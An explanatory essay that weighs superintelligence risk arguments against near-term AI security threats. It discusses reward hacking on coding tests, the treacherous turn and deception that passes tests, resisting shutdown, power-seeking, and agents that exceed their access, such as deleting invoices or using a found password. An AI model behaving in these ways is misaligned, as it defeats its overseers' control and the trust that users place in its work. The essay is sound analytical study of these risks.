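# Superintelligence risk arguments and whether they apply to near-term AI security threats

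## What would it mean for a superintelligence argument to apply to today's AI?

Superintelligence risk arguments, developed mainly by philosophers and AI researchers, conclude that an AI far more capable than people could pursue its own goals and permanently disempower humanity. For most of their history, these arguments were about machines that did not exist. AI systems now write software, operate computers and find security flaws with little step-by-step direction, and cybersecurity researchers have begun to borrow language from the arguments, describing these systems as attackers, disloyal insiders and escapees. Whether that language fits depends on what the original arguments assume and how much of it is true of today's systems.

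### Superintelligence and existential risk

Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. His 2014 definition also requires an AI to greatly exceed human ability in virtually all domains of interest. A program that no human can match at chess or hacking is therefore not a superintelligence if it does everything else badly.

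Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence leaves open what the intellect runs on, and it allows for an ensemble of networked computers. It excludes companies and the scientific community, on the grounds that these are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). A thousand copies of one AI model working on the same problem somewhat resemble both a networked ensemble and a company, so it is not obvious whether the definition covers them.

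In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They argue that human intelligence includes the ability to use tools, including AI, so an AI should be compared with people who also have AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI would surpass those people. Instead of superintelligence, they prefer to discuss a causal chain. Growing capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. The chain is useful even to someone who accepts the term "superintelligence", because it shows two separate places to intervene. People can try to keep capable systems from gaining power, or try to make sure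 that powerful systems do not act against them. Narayanan and Kapoor favor the first approach, which they think writers on superintelligence gave up on too early.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) distinguishes four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, reaching technological maturity in a dismal and irreparable form, and reaching it in good shape but then ruining humanity's prospects. An AI takeover that left people alive but without any say in their future would fit best in the third class. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, because the universe will not support life forever, so the catastrophe is dying out too early.

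Permanence is a very demanding requirement. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom held that even a world war fought with conventional weapons would not meet it, because humanity could eventually recover. Almost everything a security team deals with is recoverable by that standard. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for a month would be a disaster, but it would fall far short of this requirement.

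### How an AI agent works

Current AI systems are built around a model, which, once trained, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong. Further rounds of training shape the model for particular uses. The finished weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

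A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers add software around the model to make an AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, calls the added software scaffolding. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The scaffolding sends the model the request and a list of the tools it may use. The model produces text that includes a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model reports that the job is done or somebody stops it.

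An agent's surroundings limit what it can do. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an agent's access, the channels through which it can affect the world (such as an internet connection or a cloud account), from its permissions, the actions it is authorized to take (such as running code or spending money). Developers often add a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, but the sandbox is also software and can have bugs.

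Much of the recent progress in agents comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model against a score. On a coding task, the model makes many attempts, and a program checks each one, typically by running tests. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If an attempt gets a perfect score by a method that defeats the purpose of the task, training reinforces that method as readily as a legitimate one because the algorithm uses only the score, and the result is reward hacking.

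Reward hacking can be very simple. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models that learn to reward hack, used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct solution would not pass. A model could pass by writing a program that quits before any test runs, or one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The researchers also made a version without these loopholes and used it to train models that do not reward hack, as a comparison.

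*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) compares AI agents that take shortcuts to people who cut corners for a good score. The study is based on the July 2026 attack in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The similarity can lead observers to attribute human motives to the agents. According to the study, a person may feel tempted to cut corners, but an agent can take the same shortcut merely because it works well for the objective and tools the agent has.

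### The security vocabulary

The example for the security terms is a dental practice with a booking computer, a patient records server, and an internet-connected security camera.

The practice's threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what the practice must protect. It might describe a thief who wants patient records to sell and can reach anything with an internet connection, but will not break into the building. The camera's unchanged factory password is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method for using it, such as a short program that logs in to the camera with that password and gets from there to the server. If the thief runs the program against fifty thousand cameras of the same make and commands them together, they form a botnet. The thief can rent out the botnet or use it to flood websites with traffic,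 and the dentist may never notice that the camera is part of it.

The bookkeeper already has a login, so she could copy the patient records and sell them without using an exploit. That would be an insider threat, an attack by someone with legitimate access. The principle of least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend carrying over from cybersecurity to AI, helps against both her and the thief. It gives everyone and everything only the access that the task requires, so the dentist doesn't need to guess who will turn out to be dishonest. The bookkeeper's login opens the invoices but not the patient records, and the camera is on its own network.

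Now let the practice install an AI agent to do the billing. Harm could come about in several ways that look alike afterwards.

A thief might use his own AI agent to break in and steal the records. This is misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm and the system does what its user wants. Or the dentist might tell the billing agent to reduce the number of unpaid invoices, and it might delete them. This is misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. In this case, the dentist's instruction didn't fully capture what she wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe another cause of misalignment, in which the training goal is right but the system learns a different one. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

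Then there is plain malfunction. The billing agent misreads a surname and sends one patient's bill to another, and no rival goal explains the error. (Policy documents sometimes use the word more widely. Bengio and colleagues file loss of control itself under malfunctions.)

The superintelligence arguments are chiefly about misalignment, so an attack by a person misusing a capable AI does little to support them, however severe the attack. A real case can involve both misuse and misalignment. If an attacker tells an AI agent to steal one practice's records, and the agent breaks into three other businesses on the way because that makes the job easier, misuse explains why there was an attack, and misalignment may explain why it spread to the other businesses. The term "rogue agent" can be used for such cases without first settling the cause, because it covers any AI agent that acts outside what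 its operator has permitted.

### Three ways an argument can carry over

Saying that a superintelligence argument "applies" to the billing agent could mean three things, which require very different evidence.

The whole argument might apply to today's AI. In outline, it assumes that AI will far exceed human ability, that the AI's goals may differ from ours, and that very different goals all give reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. If everything the argument assumes were true of a system running today, that system could permanently disempower humanity, as the argument concludes. A break-in at one company, or at ten, would not establish this, because it does not test whether the system far exceeds human ability.

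Some of the premises might also hold for today's AI and support a weaker conclusion. For example, the premise that access is useful for almost any goal does not depend on superhuman ability. Suppose a dentist's billing agent cannot open a locked file, but finds the dentist's password in an old email. Using the password would get the invoices done, but it would also be a security breach. The dentist can discover the breach, change the password and restore the files, so nothing follows about the fate of humanity. But the same reasoning, without the premise of superhuman ability, still supports the conclusion that an agent could cause a security breach, which a business would want to know.

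The last possibility is that only an analogy carries over. Security teams can compare an AI agent to an insider because it has a login and could abuse it. But their knowledge of human insiders includes grudges, debts and the fear of prison, which don't help much in predicting what a model will do. The comparison may still suggest a good precaution, such as least privilege, but it cannot show how likely abuse is.

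A paper can use the word "superintelligence" without adopting the premises of the original arguments about it. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) quote Bostrom's definition, then narrow it to an AI that surpasses the best humans across virtually all cyber disciplines. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, a company that develops AI for security work. Their tests of 2025 systems gave uneven results even within that domain. The company's agent solved reverse-engineering puzzles, which involve working out what a program does from its compiled form, 774 times faster than human experts, but it was slower than they were at puzzles about breaking into running programs. Newer systems may well have closed such gaps. An AI that beat everyone at every kind of hacking would be alarming, but Bostrom's definition also includes wisdom and social skill.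 Anyone arguing that such an AI would cause permanent disempowerment would still have to show either that it had these wider abilities or that hacking alone could make up for their absence.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The time horizon is a common measure of AI agents' abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and an agent may finish them far faster than a person would.

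The length of the tasks that AI can complete has risen quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that the longest time horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours in January 2026. She forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the figure for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, although the test had so few long tasks that the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Bengio and colleagues, whose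 evidence stops before December 2025, had listed multi-day projects among the things that AI could not do independently.

The same update reported much weaker results on tasks where no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two strongest on the public rankings, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate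 AI research and development.

AI agents finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but no system is superintelligent in all domains. It is unclear how long that will remain true, because AI is now speeding up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated in November that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

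## What do the superintelligence risk arguments claim?

No single text contains the whole argument. Several writers built it up over about sixty years, and they disagree about which parts matter most. A combined version has seven premises:

1. AI can come to exceed human ability by a wide margin, possibly very fast, because AI that is good at designing AI can improve it further (the intelligence explosion).
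2. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Developers will build and deploy some highly capable systems whose goals differ seriously from what they intended (misalignment).
4. Very different goals will give these systems reasons to seek the same means, such as survival and resources (instrumental convergence).
5. Tests will not reliably expose the problem, because a system with bad goals would behave well until it was strong enough to win (the treacherous turn).
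6. One such system, or many of them between them, could then overpower humanity (decisive strategic advantage, in the case of a single system).
7. Permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion is that building advanced AI carries a serious existential risk. Some of the premises are much easier to check than others. A security incident can be evidence for or against the third, which is a prediction about real systems, but no incident could settle the seventh, because it is a value judgment.

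### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that an explosion in machine intelligence might lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

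The weak step in the argument is from a better machine to an intelligence explosion, because a machine might design a slightly better successor and then get stuck. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this as a question about returns on reinvestment, or how much further improvement each improvement produces.

In a toy model, one unit of improvement in AI makes possible *r* more units, which make possible *r*² more, and so on. The total never exceeds 2 units if *r* is 0.5, or 10 units if *r* is 0.9, but it grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. Good's reasoning makes it plausible that *r* is greater than zero, but an explosion requires *r* to reach at least 1 and stay there for a while.

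In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. Good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, and a process with many parts can be held up by its slowest part. A defender could answer that human research has coped with the first problem by adding researchers, and that AI makes this much cheaper. The second problem is harder to answer, because extra researchers don't help if the delay is somewhere else.

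Mohamed El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes an empirical case against the premise. He criticizes two works from 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he thinks both rely on a chain from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. He reports that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then leveled off, and that humans devised every major architectural advance of 2023–2025. He also reports that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

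The exam scores are poor evidence because no model can score above 100% on MMLU, so the yearly gains had to shrink as models approached that limit, regardless of how their abilities were changing. The rest of the case is already dated, since El Louadi wrote it in November 2025, a year before Cotra reported that AI was dramatically accelerating AI research.

But AI could do a growing share of AI research without *r* reaching 1. Suppose that AI takes over half the work of a research project and does it instantly. The project then takes half as long, and it can't go any faster until AI can do some of the other half. With nine tenths of the work automated, the limit is a tenfold speed-up. The remaining work may be the hardest to automate, and it could well include designing new tests of AI ability, where METR found models weak. So the feedback loop that Good described now exists, though it still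 includes people, and nobody knows whether it is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

Most of the argument still applies if AI passes human ability gradually rather than through an intelligence explosion, though people would have longer to react. But Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) point out in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey that replies to skeptics, that even a slow takeoff could take only ten or twenty years.

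### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi forever. Bostrom uses the thesis to reject the idea that a truly intelligent machine would realize that exterminating humanity was wrong.

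He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This preference is odd and perhaps irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging his life so that all his suffering fell on a Tuesday.

The orthogonality thesis is of little help in predicting what goals AI systems will actually have. Bostrom notes some exceptions to it. For instance, a very simple system might not be able to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds that intelligence and particular goals could still be strongly correlated in practice, even if every combination is possible. The thesis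 removes one reason for confidence that a superintelligence would be kind, but gives no reason to expect that it would be hostile.

A more damaging objection, from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, is that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. The claim that AI will surpass humans and escape their control is about general intelligence, which lets people think about anything, including whether their own goals are worth having. Orthogonality is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If the two premises use different senses, the conclusion does not follow. If both use the general sense, a superintelligence could question its goals, and orthogonality becomes doubtful. If both use the instrumental sense, it is unclear why humans would lose control.

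The best reply is probably to use the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout and defend the claim about loss of control separately. Bostrom allows that a system might lack some faculty needed for grasping moral facts and still be very powerful. A machine that could outplan everyone in business and war would be dangerous even if philosophers declined to call it fully intelligent. Being able to question a goal would not ensure that the machine gave it up, because it might judge that goal by its existing goals. Carlsmith's example is an AI built to lose at chess, which would not come to see winning as objectively better if it were made smarter.

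This reply makes the sixth premise harder to establish, because it now requires showing that instrumental skill alone is enough to defeat humanity. A security threat requires much less than that. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and they don't think superintelligence has anything to do with it.

The third premise, misalignment, is the prediction that a superintelligence will have bad goals. It is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot choose exactly what an AI system ends up wanting, because they grow it through training instead of designing it piece by piece. They argue that a superintelligence whose wants left out human welfare would use the resources that people need to live. El Louadi summarizes their thesis as the claim that any superhuman AI will inevitably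 kill humanity, but they limit the claim to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. Their argument therefore depends on the present state of alignment research as well as on facts about intelligence, and better methods could in principle undermine it.

Much of the disagreement about misalignment is over how severe it will be. In a second paper on these arguments, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that AI systems will be somewhat misaligned. A system that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would count. But catastrophe requires a system so misaligned that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals.

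Thorstad thinks the usual examples fall far short of this. In one, an agent was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. He argues that such failures come from simple systems with crude goals, whereas language models understand well what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

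The refusal shows that the model could tell what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do while pursuing a goal over hundreds of steps. A model can explain that programmers want working code and still learn, through reinforcement learning, to write a program that quits before the tests run. Thorstad is right, however, that cheating on a coding test is far less extreme than sacrificing humanity for a better score. Existential risk arguments have to explain why a model would go that far, but an argument about security breaches doesn't, since a mildly misaligned agent could cause a breach if it had a password it shouldn't have.

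### The treacherous turn and decisive strategic advantage

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes how testing an AI before release might fail to reveal that it is dangerous. Even an AI with goals that its makers would never accept has a reason to behave well in a sandbox, until it is too strong for anyone to stop. In Bostrom's story, driverless trucks and military drones cause some fatal accidents, which become rarer as engineers make the machines smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sandbox, and they release it because its behavior improves as its intelligence grows.

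The AI need not have been plotting from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by being helpful, charming and profitable. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable, which gives it a new way to pursue the same goal. This version has a lot in common with reward hacking and requires much less cunning than a long deception.

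The version with deception has an awkward consequence. If a treacherous AI is just as likely as a safe one to pass every test, then passing tests is no evidence of safety at all. But this is only true of a perfect deceiver. Suppose that a hostile system gives itself away in one test out of ten, and that the tests are independent. It would get through fifty tests only about once in 200 tries, so fifty clean results would be strong evidence that a system was not hostile. (Real tests are less independent than this, because a system that can recognize one test may be able to recognize the others.)

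How far a developer can trust its tests therefore depends on how well the system can hide compared with how well the testers can look, and on whether the system can tell that it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats this second ability as a separate precondition called situational awareness, which means that a system is aware that it is an AI and can tell whether it is in training or deployment. A system doesn't have to be superhuman in general to have either ability, and researchers can study both experimentally.

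It makes sense for an AI to wait for the right moment to strike only if that moment will come. For Bostrom, it comes when the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it take over the world. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on his book, members looked for historical parallels. One suggested the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others objected that the Spanish had also brought diseases and gained large numbers of local allies. Years later, another reader answered that an AI could find human allies too.

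The group also discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that even then the team would have only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. In 2014, he agreed that very fast progress could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such fast progress, he saw little reason to think that AI was exceptional.

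The idea of a single dominant AI therefore depends heavily on the intelligence explosion. With gradual progress, an AI's rivals, probably including other AI systems, would improve too. The sixth premise can avoid this problem if many systems seize power between them, as in Carlsmith's version of the argument.

### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith wrote his report in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. He puts less emphasis than earlier writers on a rapid explosion or a single dominant system, and he sets a lower bar than superintelligence. His argument is about AI systems with the following properties:

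- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans.

His examples of tasks that give power include scientific research, military strategy, persuasion and hacking. An AI that planned well and understood power might therefore qualify by hacking better than any human, even if it was mediocre at most other things.

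He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all of the premises hold by 2070.

| Carlsmith's premise | His estimate in 2021 | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
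| 3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

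Carlsmith rounds the final result to 5%. He does not report the 13.5% in the fourth row, but it follows from his estimates as the probability that misaligned AI seeks power and does roughly a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, whether or not it goes on to take over. Humanity could recover from a disaster of that size, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far below the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States by one estimate.

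The weaker conclusion is more probable because it needs fewer premises, and removing a premise can never make a chain less likely to hold. The damage threshold can also be lower than a trillion dollars. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's network might do a few million dollars of damage, possibly without outperforming the best humans at anything. The table doesn't show how likely that is, only that damage of at least a few million dollars is no less likely than damage of at least a trillion.

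These estimates are dated, and Carlsmith called them unstable even at the time. He said his central figure moved between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. His totals ranged from about 1% with low-end values for the premises to about 40% with high-end values. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The first two premises look much more likely to be true today than they did in 2021. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and act, and are competing to improve them. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the other estimates unchanged gives a 26% probability that the first four premises are all true, and about 10% that all six are. These figures are not a forecast, because someone who had known in 2021 how quickly agents would improve might well have changed the other estimates too. It is also still debatable whether any current system has strategic awareness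 in Carlsmith's sense.

People are also often reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises and multiplying their probabilities tends to lower the total. To check for this, Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, although he admitted that he had grown used to his earlier numbers. He also noted that AI could seize power even if some of the six premises were false, which would make the total too low.

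Some skeptics see the long chain as a weakness of the argument, since a failure at any link would prevent the apocalypse. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject this, arguing that AI is already harmful and will become more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the skeptics, who can accept that AI does harm and still doubt it will grow into permanent disempowerment.

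### Which premises require superhuman ability?

The table below uses the seven premises of the combined argument, with Carlsmith's fourth premise added because it concerns damage short of a takeover.

| Premise | Does it require superhuman ability? | What else does it depend on? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence explosion | Not at the start, though the result is superhuman by definition | Each improvement in AI must make enough further improvement possible |
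| 2. Orthogonality | No | "Intelligence" must mean skill at achieving goals |
| 3. Serious misalignment | No | Developers must fail to control or detect what a system learns to pursue |
| 4. Instrumental convergence | No, at least for modest aims such as getting access to a file | The system must be able to work out that the means would help |
| 5. Treacherous turn | For deception, only enough skill to fool the testers; for a successful takeover, see premise 6 | The system must recognize tests, or find a harmful option only after release |
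| Carlsmith's fourth premise: enormous damage short of takeover | Yes, in at least some tasks that give power, possibly including hacking | Warning signs must fail to prompt an adequate response |
| 6. Overpowering humanity | Yes, either in one superintelligence or across many systems that beat people at tasks that give power | Human defenses, and any AI systems on the human side, must fail |
| 7. Existential catastrophe | No | The loss of control must be permanent, and the future under AI control must be much worse |

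## Would a less capable AI also have reasons to seek access and avoid shutdown?

Security researchers use instrumental convergence more often than any other premise from the superintelligence arguments, probably because it seems to require little intelligence of the AI. People with very different goals all have uses for money, and a password could likewise help both an AI agent that does billing and one trying to take over the world. But writers have defended several versions of the premise, and some are much stronger claims than others.

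### Drives and convergent means

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that almost all advanced goal-seeking systems would try to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers counteracted them. Long before any AI could hack, he warned that, without special precautions, a system would resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and take resources regardless of anyone else's safety.

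Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games once it is unplugged, so if it always picks the action with the best expected result, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

A 2018 post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, a project at Utrecht University, objects that Omohundro's reasoning makes no sense for a chess program. The program searches only through chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. Guarding the plug is not a chess move, so the search would not include it even with more computing power. This is correct about chess programs, but an AI agent with a terminal can do much more, such as read files, start programs and change settings, perhaps including those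 of the software meant to stop it. Whether Omohundro's reasoning applies to a system depends at least as much on what the system can do and foresee as on how intelligent it is.

Bostrom's list of convergent means is similar to Omohundro's: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology, and resources. Bostrom limits the thesis to agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence", which may not be very high for a modest aim. Goal preservation is disputed even for a superintelligence. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

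Bostrom also infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means would help with a wide range of goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

Thorstad adds a third claim, that agents would pursue these means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He gives the example that he hopes to receive his salary every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he cares about things besides money. The existential risk argument depends on this third claim, but an argument about security breaches does not.

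### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the premise a mathematical basis. To illustrate the main idea, suppose an agent can either shut down, which has one outcome, or stay on and choose between three others. An observer who doesn't know what the agent values assigns each of the four outcomes a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so shutting down is best in one case out of four and staying on is best in the other three. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best 99 times out of 100. When the agent stays on, it does so because shutting down would rule out the outcome it values most, not because it values survival for its own sake.

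The theorem does not require random draws. Take any four different values, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and in the other 18 the 10 goes to an outcome that the agent can reach only by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, then at least as many reassignments of the rewards favor the action with more options as favor the other. This is the sense in which "most" goals favor keeping options open.

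Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by the average value of the best future the agent can reach. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown scores 1/2, the average of one draw, and staying on scores 3/4, the average of the highest of three. This definition does not involve power over people. They also apply their results to the video game Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but the usual score is replaced with another goal, a patient player still does best by avoiding the ghosts in most cases, because dying leaves only one final screen.

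The proof assumes that the agent always finds the best possible policy, in a world with finitely many states that it can observe completely. Real agents don't always find the best policy, and they can't observe their world completely. Alexander Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect the main conclusions to generalize. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many non-optimal decision-makers, provided that changing their target reliably redirects their choices. Turner, the lead researcher on the original theorem, has since written on his website, turntrout, that the focus on optimal policies is misleading for alignment.

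An agent's patience also affects how likely it is to prefer staying on. The discount rate, γ, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. At 0, only the next step counts, and close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. In the example, suppose that an agent that stays on first spends one step running, and that this step also has a random value. A completely short-sighted agent compares only that step with shutdown, so it is equally likely to prefer either. If all the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that staying on is best is 1/2 + γ/4. That is 50% for the short-sighted agent, 62.5% when γ is 0.5, and nearly 75% for a very patient one. An agent whose task ends in an hour is similar to the short-sighted agent, since it gains nothing from options that open up next year.

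### Random goals and trained ones

The theorem counts every reassignment of rewards equally, but developers do not pick a reward at random from these reassignments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a reward free of bad incentives may still be hard to specify.

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random, and still reaches a much weaker conclusion. He draws them from all the desires it could have about the whole course of events, including how it spends its own time. For instance, an agent that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize resources. Gallow proves that in a single choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favor either one. With more options, or with further choices to come, he finds biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping one's current desires, and having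 more choices later, but none toward survival, resources or technology as such. The biases can also be small. In one of his examples with three options, the agent's most likely choice has a probability of about 38%, compared with 33% if all three were equally likely.

The two results are compatible because they describe outcomes differently. The agent in the four-outcome example cares only about where it ends up, while Gallow's agent may care about every step along the way. Gallow finds a bias toward having more choices, which is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but this bias need not favor attacking people. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, since it might leave fewer other agents to interact with.

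Gallow has a good answer to people who predict disaster from complete ignorance of an AI's goals. But his even odds assume that the goals are random, and a working AI agent's goals are not. Developers train agents to finish jobs, and an agent that is switched off or locked out of a file often can't finish. Gallow himself thinks it's a fair point that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task.

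In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad raised five challenges to theorems of this kind, and his 2026 paper presses three against Turner and colleagues. One replaces the shutdown outcome with nine harmless ones, such as counting sheep in various ways, in a place he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these outcomes but can never leave. Nine of the twelve outcomes are now in Dreamland, so by the same counting, a patient agent would go there in three cases out of four. If the counting were a good guide to behavior, engineers could solve the shutdown problem by adding harmless outcomes like these. That is hard to believe. A sensible agent would probably treat Dreamland much like shutdown, which would mean that the number of outcomes is not a good guide to what the agent will do.

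Thorstad next objects that the reassigned rewards don't influence the agent. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if 18 of the 24 possible assignments would have made it stay on. Those assignments matter only if training could easily have produced one of them. Thorstad gives the example of helping an old lady across the street. He could commit many crimes instead, including robbing her, but he doesn't think that makes it mere luck that he helps.

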